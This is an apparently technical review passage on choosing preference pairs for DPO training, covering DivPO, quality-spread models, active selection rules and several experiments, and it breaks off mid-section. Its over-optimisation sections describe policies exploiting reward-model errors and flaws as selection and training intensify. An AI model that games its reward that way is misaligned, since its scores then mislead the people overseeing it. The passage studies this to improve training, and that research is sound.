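Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss and the policy's own samples but changes which responses form the pair. Lanchantin and colleagues sample a pool of responses, score them with a reward model, and form two groups from those near the top and bottom of the reward range. The chosen response is the rarest in the top group, and the rejected response is the most common in the bottom group. This teaches the policy to write good but unusual responses more often.

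A setting $\rho$ determines how much of the reward range each group covers. If rewards run from 2 to 12 and $\rho = 30\%$, the top group contains every response scoring at least 9 and the bottom group every response scoring at most 5. At $\rho = 0$, the method pairs the best response with the worst. A response can count as rare because it has a low probability under the policy, uses uncommon words, or is rated as rare by another language model.

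In the invented-person task, all valid outputs had the same reward, so DivPO mostly paired rare valid outputs with common ones. Online DivPO raised the share of distinct values to 54.1%, compared with 8.5% for online DPO, while 99.8% of its outputs remained valid.

In another task, the policy had to list five words for a story with a given title. The training pairs came from pools of 100 responses per title. With $\rho = 30\%$, DivPO's output was 74.6% more varied than DPO's, measured by distinct words, and scored 6.4% lower on quality. The best DivPO model that defined rarity by probability had 35.1% more distinct words than the starting model, but the best one that used a language model's judgment of rarity had only 2% more.

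The advantage was much smaller in complete stories. The untrained Llama model wrote these from the word lists, 16 for each title:

| Source of the word lists | Distinct words | Quality (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 10\%$ | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 30\%$ | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 50\%$ | 921 | 0.1528 |

At $\rho = 30\%$, DivPO's stories had 15% more distinct words than DPO's, but without DPO's small gain in quality over the starting model. At $\rho = 10\%$, DivPO kept about half of that gain, but its stories still had fewer distinct words than the starting model's. Distinct words are only a rough substitute for distinct ideas, which the experiment did not count.

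## What a selection rule can gain from a given pool

A selection rule can only choose among responses that are already in the pool. A rich pool could make the rule less useful, because almost any pair might be good enough, or more useful, because the pool might contain better responses. Two small illustrative models show that either can happen, depending on which property of the pool "rich" refers to. The models use simple assumptions and are not fitted to experimental data.

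### Finding better responses

Suppose the true quality of the $M$ responses in a pool follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A judge gives each response a score that has correlation $\rho$ with its true quality. At $\rho = 1$ the judge ranks the responses perfectly, and at $\rho = 0$ the scores are noise. If quality and score are jointly normal, a response that scores $z$ standard deviations above average has an expected quality of $\mu + \rho\sigma z$.

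Let $e_M$ be the expected maximum of $M$ independent standard normal numbers. The top-scored response then has an expected quality of $\mu + \rho\sigma e_M$. Under random selection the judge still labels the pair, so the chosen response is the better-scored of two, with an expected quality of $\mu + \rho\sigma e_2$. Selection therefore raises the expected quality of the chosen response by

$$\rho\,\sigma\,(e_M - e_2)$$

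| Pool size $M$ | $e_M$ | Gain at $\rho = 1$ | Gain at $\rho = 0.5$ | Scores needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.47σ | 0.23σ | 4 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.86σ | 0.43σ | 8 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.20σ | 0.60σ | 16 |

(The gains use unrounded values of $e_M$.)

With eight responses, a perfect judge finds a chosen response that is 0.86 standard deviations better than random selection would, and a judge with $\rho = 0.5$ gains half as much. The gain is zero if all the responses are equally good ($\sigma = 0$), if the scores are noise ($\rho = 0$), or if the pool contains only one possible pair ($M = 2$). Otherwise, the gain grows in proportion to the spread in quality.

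This gain requires scoring eight responses instead of two. A developer could use the same eight scores to label four random pairs instead of one better pair. Improving the judge can also help more than enlarging the pool. A judge with $\rho = 0.5$ needs about 32 responses to find one as good as a perfect judge finds among four.

Pairing the top-scored response with the lowest-scored one also widens the score gap within the pair. For a pool of four, the model predicts a gap 1.8 times as wide as in a random pair, close to the doubling that Noukhovitch and colleagues observed.

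### Finding informative pairs

The other model ignores quality and counts how many labels are useful. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the possible pairs is informative, meaning the policy learns something useful from them. Random selection picks an informative pair with probability $p$, while a perfect rule always picks one, so the perfect rule finds $1/p$ times as many with the same number of labels.

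If a fraction $p = 0.8$ of the pairs in a pool are informative, 1,000 labels give 800 informative pairs under random selection and 1,000 under a perfect rule, or 1.25 times as many. At $p = 0.1$, the perfect rule finds 10 times as many as random selection. Selection is therefore less valuable when most pairs in the pool are informative. *Random Is Hard to Beat* suggests this as the reason its selection rule hardly improved on random selection.

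In practice, selection rules make mistakes, and these matter most when $p$ is high. If 70% of the pairs a rule picks are informative, it finds seven times as many informative pairs as random selection when $p = 0.1$, but fewer when $p = 0.8$.

Good responses do not necessarily make an informative pair. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, study which pairs a developer should label to train a reward model. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a response's embedding coordinates, with unknown weights. A label on a pair then gives information only about the direction in which the two embeddings differ. If $b$ is the difference between the embeddings, each labelled pair adds $bb^\top$ to a matrix $V$ that measures how much information the labels give about each direction. Their method selects pairs to minimize the largest remaining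 uncertainty, $\max_b b^\top V^{-1} b$.

Two excellent responses with nearly the same embedding have a difference close to zero, so comparing them provides almost no information. If one pair's difference is 50 times shorter than another's in the same direction, it adds only 1/2,500 as much to $V$. Scheid and colleagues prove that the reward lost by relying on the learned reward model shrinks roughly as $d/\sqrt{T}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $T$ the number of labels. No selection rule can do much better in the worst case. They suggest that their method would also help DPO, but they did not test this.

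Training a reward model requires only the information in the label, so comparing two bad responses can still be useful. DPO also moves the policy towards the chosen response, so the quality of that response matters separately from how informative the comparison is.

### How the two models fit together

The models measure different things: how good the chosen response is, and how many labels are useful. Maths problems show how the two can diverge. Suppose a policy solves a problem with a certain probability, and a pair is informative if one response is correct and the other is not:

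| Responses that are correct | Standard deviation of reward | Chosen response correct, random pair | Chosen response correct, best of 8 | Informative pairs ($p$) | Upper limit $1/p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 19% | 57% | 18% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 75% | 99.6% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 99.75% | almost 100% | 9.5% | 10.5 |

On the easiest problem, selection can hardly improve the chosen response, which is nearly always correct. But most random pairs contain two correct responses, so a rule that avoids such pairs saves many labels. When the policy solves a problem half the time, selection makes the chosen response correct much more often, but it can at most double the number of informative pairs.

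The factor $1/p$ is an upper limit, because some pools contain no informative pair. At a 95% success rate, about two thirds of pools of eight responses contain none, so a rule that takes one pair from every prompt finds only 3.5 times as many informative pairs as random selection. To get close to the limit of 10.5, the rule would have to skip those prompts and use their labels on other prompts.

A pool can have both a wide quality spread and a high share of informative pairs. The wide spread makes selecting the best response valuable, but because few pairs are useless, a selection rule gains little by avoiding them. Which effect matters more depends on how training on the pairs changes the policy.

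### From selected pairs to the trained policy

Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss directly from the data, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. If the two responses in a pair are independent draws from these distributions, the best policy is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

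The trained policy should write a response more often if that response appears more often among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. A selection rule affects the policy by changing the ratio of these two frequencies.

The formula also explains why making rejected responses worse may have little effect. Suppose a response makes up 0.1% of the chosen responses. Whether it makes up 10% or 20% of the rejected ones, the ratio is tiny, and the best policy almost never produces it. Adding good responses to the chosen side changes the ratio more.

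Pan and colleagues go further and argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the policy can become. If the rejected responses come from the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the best policy reproduces the distribution of chosen responses. But $\beta$ is usually much smaller. For example, a reference policy might write a good response half the time and a bad one otherwise, while the good response makes up 60% of the chosen set. The best policy then writes the good response 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. So the formula allows the policy to become better on average than its chosen responses. The same reasoning explains how a policy can learn from the difference between two weak responses, an approach known as delta learning.

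Independence is a strong assumption, since a judge normally chooses between two specific responses. Suppose every pair for a prompt compares the same responses A and B, and A wins 73% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when their implicit rewards differ by 1. The formula gives a difference of 2 because it treats A's 73% share of chosen responses and its 27% share of rejected responses as separate evidence. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction in which the data changes the policy than to the size of the change.

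#### Responses that no pair contains

Pan and colleagues also prove that a gradient step on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a high-reward response that appears in no pair. The probability of a response that does appear rises if it beats its opponents more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and falls if it beats them less often. For example, a response that wins 70% of its comparisons becomes more likely if the predicted rate is 60% and less likely if it is 80%. A selection rule that changes a response's opponents can therefore change whether its probability rises or falls.

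The proof assumes that training can adjust each response's log-ratio independently, but real policies share parameters between responses, and their probabilities must sum to one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with three responses. In the dataset, the first response beats the second once and loses to it once. Splitting the probability equally between these two minimises the loss, but so does giving almost all of it to the third response, which the judge has never seen.

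They also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two paths through a decision tree. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the probability of both paths fell, and some unseen paths gained a substantial share of the probability. Song and colleagues studied the same kind of drift in connection with coverage.

The DPO loss never directly rewards a response that appears in no pair, although training can change that response's probability as a side effect. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) describes a similar restriction, that the training signal covers only the two stored responses, and proposes penalising the response that the reference policy would produce by always picking the most likely token. No selection rule can directly teach a response that the pool lacks, so the quality of the best response in the pool still matters.

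#### Fixed chosen responses and fresh rejected ones

Pan and colleagues prove that DPO is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses when those responses stay fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the policy.

When the implicit rewards are small, the weight in the DPO gradient is close to one half. The update then raises the log-probability of a chosen response and lowers that of a random response from the policy by about the same weight. On average, the downward part cancels out:

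$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x) = 0$$

Each response pushes the policy away from itself, but the policy samples responses in proportion to their probabilities, which must always sum to one, so the pushes have no average direction. With $\pi^*$ as the distribution of fixed chosen responses, what remains is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\beta}{2} \nabla_\theta \left( -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \right)$$

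The first term is the loss for supervised fine-tuning, and the second pulls the policy weakly towards the reference policy.

The approximation requires chosen and rejected responses to be independent and the margin between their implicit rewards to be small. At a margin of 1, it gives a weight of 0.25, close to the true 0.269. At a margin of 3, it gives −0.25, which has the wrong sign, while the true weight is 0.047.

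In Pan and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning and DPO with fresh rejected responses nevertheless gave similar results. With one dataset, supervised fine-tuning reached a length-adjusted win rate of 18.7% on AlpacaEval, and DPO reached 19.0%. With another dataset, the rates were 35.8% and 37.6%.

The cancellation holds only if the rejected response is a random sample from the policy. If a rule picks the worst of eight responses, the rejected responses follow a different distribution and their average effect is no longer zero. The theorem therefore does not rule out a benefit from selecting the rejected response.

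### Testing chosen quality, rejected quality and the gap

To measure these effects, Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had previously had only supervised fine-tuning. They used prompts from UltraFeedback and Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Each prompt had five responses, which a large reward model sorted into tiers from best to worst. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval in per cent, averaged over three runs:

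| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected one from high to worst added only 2.9. The rejected responses had less effect even though their average reward changed more, falling by 5.3 across the tiers while that of the chosen responses rose by 4.0. Per unit of reward, improving the chosen response added about five times as many points.

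Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend for the rejected responses, but on UltraFeedback the win rate rose with each drop in their quality, so the effect looks small rather than absent. Good chosen responses did not help on every benchmark either. With Open Assistant 2, every version of DPO lowered the model's accuracy on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, from 74.3% to between 66.5% and 72.7%.

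Another set of runs varied the quality of the chosen responses and the gap within pairs separately, using UltraFeedback:

| Average reward of chosen responses | Average gap in reward | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The win rates follow the quality of the chosen responses exactly. Even the widest gap, 4.51, did not make up for slightly worse chosen responses. When the chosen responses stayed the same, a wider gap added only 1.4 and 0.8 points. The paper also reports gains of 4.6 and 3.0 points from wider gaps at "constant" chosen quality, but the chosen responses in those comparisons were also better, by 0.58 and 1.44 units of reward.

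These results suggest that a selection rule should focus on finding a good chosen response, which is what the quality-spread model measures. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that also suggests this, in which pairing the best response with a random other one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

The results of Pan and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Tang and colleagues, who gained little from excellent responses, possibly because those responses lacked variety. Pan and colleagues also trained offline on pools with a very wide spread. A policy's own samples usually differ less, so the same rule would gain less from them.

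#### Adding responses from the starting policy

Pan and colleagues then replaced some of the pairs with ones that included a response from the starting policy. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, they sampled eight responses from this policy and kept the one with the highest reward. If this response beat the existing chosen response, it became the chosen response and the old one became the rejected response. Otherwise, the new response became the rejected response.

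| Quality of original chosen responses | No on-policy responses | 10% of prompts | 20% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best tier | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Medium tier | 26.7 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

(The published baseline for the second row is 25.8, but that is the score of the run with low-tier chosen responses. The average reward stated for this dataset matches the medium tier, which scored 26.7.)

Replacing a tenth of the pairs in the better dataset added 4.9 points, more than varying the quality of the rejected responses across its whole range had. Doubling the share to 20% added nothing further. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy responses amplify the benefit of good data but cannot compensate for bad data. The experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from the source of the responses, because picking the best of eight could also raise the quality of the chosen response. With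 the better dataset, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 56.7 and 56.4 after the replacement.

### Selecting the judge's errors

The top-scored response in a pool usually ranks first partly because of its quality and partly because of the judge's errors. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that quality and error then contribute to a high score, on average, in proportion to their variances.

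At $\rho = 0.5$, the error has three times the variance of quality. The best-scored of eight responses beats the average score by about 2.85σ, of which 0.71σ is real quality and 2.14σ is error. The chosen response in a random pair beats the average by only 1.13σ, of which 0.28σ is real quality and 0.85σ is error. Choosing the best of eight instead multiplies both parts by about 2.5, so the chosen response's score is more inflated, but the response is also better. Under these assumptions, stronger selection never lowers true quality.

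In practice it can. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised responses against the smaller models, either by picking the best of $n$ or with PPO. In both cases the true reward first rose and then fell. For the best of $n$, a simple curve fits the true reward:

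$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence that selection creates, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ depend on the judge. The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$. Larger judges and more labels gave better results, while judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

A pool of eight responses gives $d \approx 1.1$, while the largest pools tested, with 60,000 responses, give 3.2. Selecting once from a small pool therefore has a fairly mild effect. But online DPO selects again at every step, from the responses of a policy already trained on earlier selections, so the effect can build up.

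The decline means that the judge's errors can't all be independent and normally distributed. For example, suppose a judge is perfect except that 1% of responses have a flaw which always earns the top score, and their true quality is 2σ below average:

| Pool size | Pools with a flawed response | Quality of chosen response without the flaw | Quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.56σ | 0.51σ |
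| 8 | 8% | 1.42σ | 1.16σ |
| 16 | 15% | 1.77σ | 1.21σ |
| 64 | 47% | 2.34σ | 0.28σ |

With 64 responses, selection does worse than labelling a random pair, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response that the judge badly misjudges. The same judge also labels the random pairs, but its labels reward the flaw in only 2% of them, compared with 8% of the pairs that a rule chooses from eight responses.

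#### Over-optimisation in direct preference methods

DPO can exploit errors even without further selection, because its implicit reward is also an imperfect estimate. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$. As weaker constraints let the policies move further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak constraints, performance often peaked after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was less prone to the problem than DPO or SLiC.

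*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models trained on UltraFeedback. For every model tested, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes and then dropped sharply. Stopping when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest did not produce the best policy.

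Both studies trained on fixed pairs and varied how far or how long the policy trained, but not how strongly a judge selected the pairs, so they are only indirect evidence about selection rules. They show that a policy can keep fitting its pairs after its responses have started to get worse. If a rule has also selected many pairs that the judge ranked wrongly, the policy has more errors to learn.

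Barla and colleagues propose splitting the pairs into separate subsets and training one policy on each. During generation, their method gives a response a high probability only if every policy does, so an error learned by just one policy has less influence. For a Llama model, the method's win rate against the starting model was 76.1%, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation. However, generation is slower, and very small subsets make each policy worse. The benefits of this kind of caution may not carry over to later online training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative offline training can make models exploit a reward more once online training begins.

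## Selection rules tested on the model's own responses

To save labels, a selection rule must predict which pairs will be informative before the judge sees them, an approach called *active preference learning*. Most of these rules use the policy's own probabilities, which require no labels, but they differ in which pairs they select, and two of the best-known rules select opposite pairs.

### What each rule assumes

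| Rule | What it selects | What it needs before labelling | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt entropy | Prompts whose responses are hard to predict | Several responses per prompt | The policy learns most where it is unsure what to write |
| Large margin | Pairs whose implicit rewards differ most | Log-probabilities under two models | Many of the policy's confident rankings are wrong |
| Small margin | Pairs with nearly equal implicit rewards | Log-probabilities under two models | The policy's confident rankings are mostly right |
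| Best against worst | The highest-scored and lowest-scored response | The judge's score for every response | Extreme scores reflect real quality |
| Optimal design | Pairs that differ in ways not yet covered | Features or gradients for every response | A simple model links these to the reward |

Pairing the best response with the worst can shorten training, but it doesn't reduce the labeling needed, because the judge has to score every response in the pool first.

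Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) proposed the entropy and large-margin rules for DPO in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. To estimate the entropy of a prompt, they sample eight responses and average their negative log-probabilities. Each negative log-probability is summed over all tokens, so the rule favours prompts with long answers even when uncertainty per token is no higher. The estimate also requires extra generation, and choosing prompts can save generation only if a rule can rank them without sampling responses first.

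The case for large margins comes from the weight in the DPO gradient, which is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank a pair confidently and wrongly. But before labelling, nobody knows which confident rankings are wrong. Suppose the implicit rewards of a pair differ by $m$, and the policy ranks such pairs correctly with probability $a$. The weight is $\sigma(-m)$ if the ranking is right and $\sigma(m)$ if it is wrong, so on average it is

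$$a\,\sigma(-m) + (1-a)\,\sigma(m) = \tfrac{1}{2} - (2a-1)\left(\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A pair with no margin always has a weight of one half. Pairs with a large margin have a higher average weight only if the policy ranks them correctly less than half the time. At a margin of 3, the average weight is 0.59 if the policy ranks 40% of pairs correctly and 0.41 if it ranks 60% correctly. At 95%, the accuracy that the Bradley-Terry model implies for this margin, the average weight is 0.09. The choice between large and small margins therefore depends on how accurate the implicit rewards already are.

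Optimal design looks at a whole set of pairs instead of scoring each one separately. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, adapted it to DPO by assuming that a response's log-probability depends linearly on a list of features from the model's last layer. If $\phi$ is the difference between the features of two responses, and $\mu$ the probability the policy gives to the first one winning, labelling the pair adds

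$$\beta^2 \mu (1-\mu)\, \phi\phi^\top$$

to an information matrix $H$, like the matrix $V$ in Scheid and colleagues' method. The method is a *D-optimal* design, meaning that it tries to make the determinant of $H$ as large as possible. As *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains, a larger determinant means a smaller region in which the true parameters are likely to lie.

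In practice the rule picks one pair at a time, each time the one with the highest $\mu(1-\mu)\,\phi^\top H^{-1} \phi$. Suppose earlier labels give $H$ a value of 100 in one direction and 2 in another. If $\mu$ is equal for both pairs, a pair that differs by 1 in the well-covered direction scores in proportion to 1/100, and a pair that differs by only 0.5 in the other direction scores in proportion to 0.25/2, over 12 times as much. The factor $\mu(1-\mu)$ is 0.25 at a margin of zero and about 0.045 at a margin of 3, so optimal design also favors small margins, unless the responses in a large-margin pair differ much more in their features.

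### Studies that found gains

#### Large margins with few labels

Muldrew and colleagues tested their rules on two small models, a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters that continued film reviews and a Pythia model with 805 million that summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 was the judge. In each round, the policy wrote one pair of responses for each of 4,000 review openings or 2,048 posts, and the rule selected 128 pairs for labelling. Because each prompt had only one pair, the rule chose among prompts, not among responses to the same prompt. After each round, they trained the starting model again on all the labels collected so far.

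The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over nine runs. The comparison is with the starting model for reviews and with human-written summaries for posts:

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Large margin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Reviews | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews | 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Reviews | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
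| Summaries | 128 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Summaries | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries | 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| Summaries | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

The standard errors are between 0.3 and 1.7 points. On reviews, the large-margin rule led random selection by 6 points at 256 labels, well beyond the noise, but by only 2 points at 768. With 512 labels, the combined rule did about as well as random selection did with 768. On summaries, the lead grew to 4 points. Selecting by entropy alone hardly helped.

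In the first round, the policy was still identical to the reference policy, so every implicit reward and every margin was zero, and the margin rule could not rank the pairs. This fits the near-ties at 128 labels.

The random baseline used the same number of labels, equally fresh responses and the same training, so it is a fair comparison for a developer who is short of labels. But it needed far less computation, because the margin rule required generating about 31 pairs of reviews for every pair labelled.

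#### Small margins after earlier preference training

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. Their policy was Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning and a round of offline DPO on data from UltraFeedback. It generated eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt. They compared selecting pairs by smallest margin, by largest margin and at random, first within each prompt and then across all prompts. PairRM labelled the pairs.

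On AlpacaEval, small margins did better than random selection and large margins did worse, both within prompts and across them. This held with either GPT-4 or PairRM as the evaluator. For selection across prompts, Yang and colleagues trained one policy on the 15,000 pairs with the largest margins and another on the 15,000 with the smallest, then added the remaining 5,000 pairs to each set. The first policy improved significantly and the second got significantly worse. The pairs added to the second set had the largest margins, so they seem to have harmed training.

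They also ran three rounds with 5,000 labelled pairs in each. Random selection helped for the first round or two and then made the policy worse, while selecting pairs with small margins kept improving it. How they divided the labels between rounds mattered less. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, the win rate was 13.5% when most labels came early, 13.1% with an even split and 12.1% when most came late. With PairRM as the evaluator, the even split did slightly better than putting most labels early.

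For its random baseline within prompts, the study used the first two of the eight responses to each prompt. The responses are independent samples, so the first two are as random as any other pair.

#### Which margin to prefer

Yang and colleagues suggest that large margins worked for Muldrew and colleagues because training began without earlier preference data and used very few labels, so confident pairs could change the model more. The formula for the average weight supports a version of this explanation. After 128 labels, a small model's implicit rewards can easily be confident and wrong, and Muldrew and colleagues found that their rule selected many pairs the model had ranked confidently but incorrectly. Yang and colleagues' policy had learned from far more data. Within prompts, it ranked 63% of the largest-margin pairs correctly, compared with 55% of the smallest-margin ones, and at those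 accuracies large margins reduce the average weight.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change during training. On Llama-2-7B, the large-margin rule did well in the first iteration but ended up worse than random selection. The paper suggests that early in training, large margins identify pairs the policy ranks wrongly, and later mostly pairs it already ranks correctly. This explanation can't apply to the first selection, when all margins are zero, but it could apply soon afterwards.

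The two findings are compatible if training works best when it starts with large-margin pairs and moves to smaller margins as the implicit rewards become more accurate. No study here tested such a schedule directly. The experiments also differ in model size, dataset and number of labels, so the accuracy of the implicit rewards may not be the only reason the findings disagree.

#### Optimal design

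Lin and colleagues' own rule, ActiveDPO, is a form of optimal design that uses the gradient of the implicit reward instead of fixed features. The gradient describes how training on a response would change the policy, so the rule selects pairs that would change the policy differently from earlier pairs. A gradient has as many entries as the model has trainable parameters, so Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

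In each round, the current policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the rule selected 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs. Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions, with a reward model as the judge. ActiveDPO produced policies with a higher average reward than random selection, the large-margin rule or an older optimal-design method. In one of the Llama-2 experiments, the advantage had almost disappeared by the last round. Lin and colleagues note that selection rules tend to perform more similarly on larger models and on noisy data.

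The random baseline again used fresh responses and the same training, so the comparison is fair. But the evaluation used only 100 prompts per task, and the reward model that labelled the pairs also scored the responses. A higher reward could therefore partly come from exploiting that model better.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether different policies need different pairs. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different halves of a dataset and then trained both on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that gave one copy its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. This supports choosing pairs with the policy's own gradients rather than with a separate model.

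Kveton and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about a policy's own responses. Their language-model test used 5,000 prompts from Nectar, a public preference dataset, with two fixed responses for each prompt. They measured how well the trained model ranked these responses, but Tang and colleagues had found that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to how well a policy writes. The best version of their method, ADPO+, uses labels for the entire pool to choose training pairs, so it reduces computation but not the number of labels needed. The version that labels only the pairs it selects was among the best three of five methods at larger sample sizes. At the largest size, the rules could not differ much because each selected 4,096 of the 5,000 pairs.

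Optimal design helped much more in a simulation that was built from image data and matched the method's assumptions. ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 pairs to reach the lowest maximum error that random selection achieved with 32,768.

Kveton and colleagues also prove that the largest error in the policy's log-odds shrinks roughly as $d/\sqrt{n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) points out that this is a worst-case guarantee. With the 4,096 features in Kveton and colleagues' language-model test and 4,096 labels, the ratio is 64, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their assumptions already limit the error to about 2, so the guarantee becomes informative for such a model only after roughly four million labels. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

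#### Best against worst in larger pools

Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that training on best-against-worst pairs worked less well as the policy generated more responses per prompt. They got better results by choosing a rejected response about two standard deviations below the average reward instead of the lowest one. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of eight responses is typically only 1.4 standard deviations below average, and a pool needs about 30 responses before the worst is typically two below, so the change matters mainly for large pools. They compared ways of using a judge's scores, and the comparison doesn't show how many labels a selection rule could save.

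### "Random Is Hard to Beat"

Oh and colleagues tested whether active selection still helps with newer models and a policy that trains continuously on its own responses. They combined the two rules from Muldrew and colleagues, first keeping the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest margins. They compared this with random selection under the same labelling budget.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B on three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and following general instructions. They used a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, only for general instructions. The prompts for each task came from 10,000 examples in public datasets. The judges included DeBERTa (an older and fairly weak reward model), the stronger Skywork, the safety-focused Beaver and three sizes of GPT-5. They ran every combination with three random seeds.

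Each result consists of a win rate and a benchmark change. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained policy's response to the response from the same model before DPO. The benchmark change is the average change in accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which could reveal damage that the win rate does not reflect.

#### Win rates

With GPT-5 judges, random selection did better every time. The table gives means and standard deviations over the three seeds, in per cent for win rates and in percentage points for benchmark changes:

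| Task | Policy | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark change, random / active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 ± 2.9 | 78.5 ± 5.2 | +0.06 / +1.18 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | +0.48 / +0.71 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 ± 2.2 | 65.1 ± 3.1 | +0.33 / +0.79 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 | +0.09 / +0.05 |
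| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 ± 2.7 | 51.6 ± 1.4 | −0.09 / −0.06 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 1.5 | +0.31 / −0.04 |

The gap of almost 19 points for Qwen3-1.7B is far larger than the variation between seeds. On general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B had win rates of 49% to 52% after training with the active rule, so the judges found it no better than before DPO, although random selection did improve it.

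Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and policy. Some of the active rule's apparent successes come from settings in which single runs collapsed. In the 20 settings where the benchmark change varied by less than 10 points between seeds, random selection won 16 times, and the active rule's largest lead was 2 points. Oh and colleagues call the rule's advantage negligible, but judging by these figures, it seems the rule was often worse than random selection.

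#### Collapse

In the other seven settings, at least one method had a very large standard deviation:

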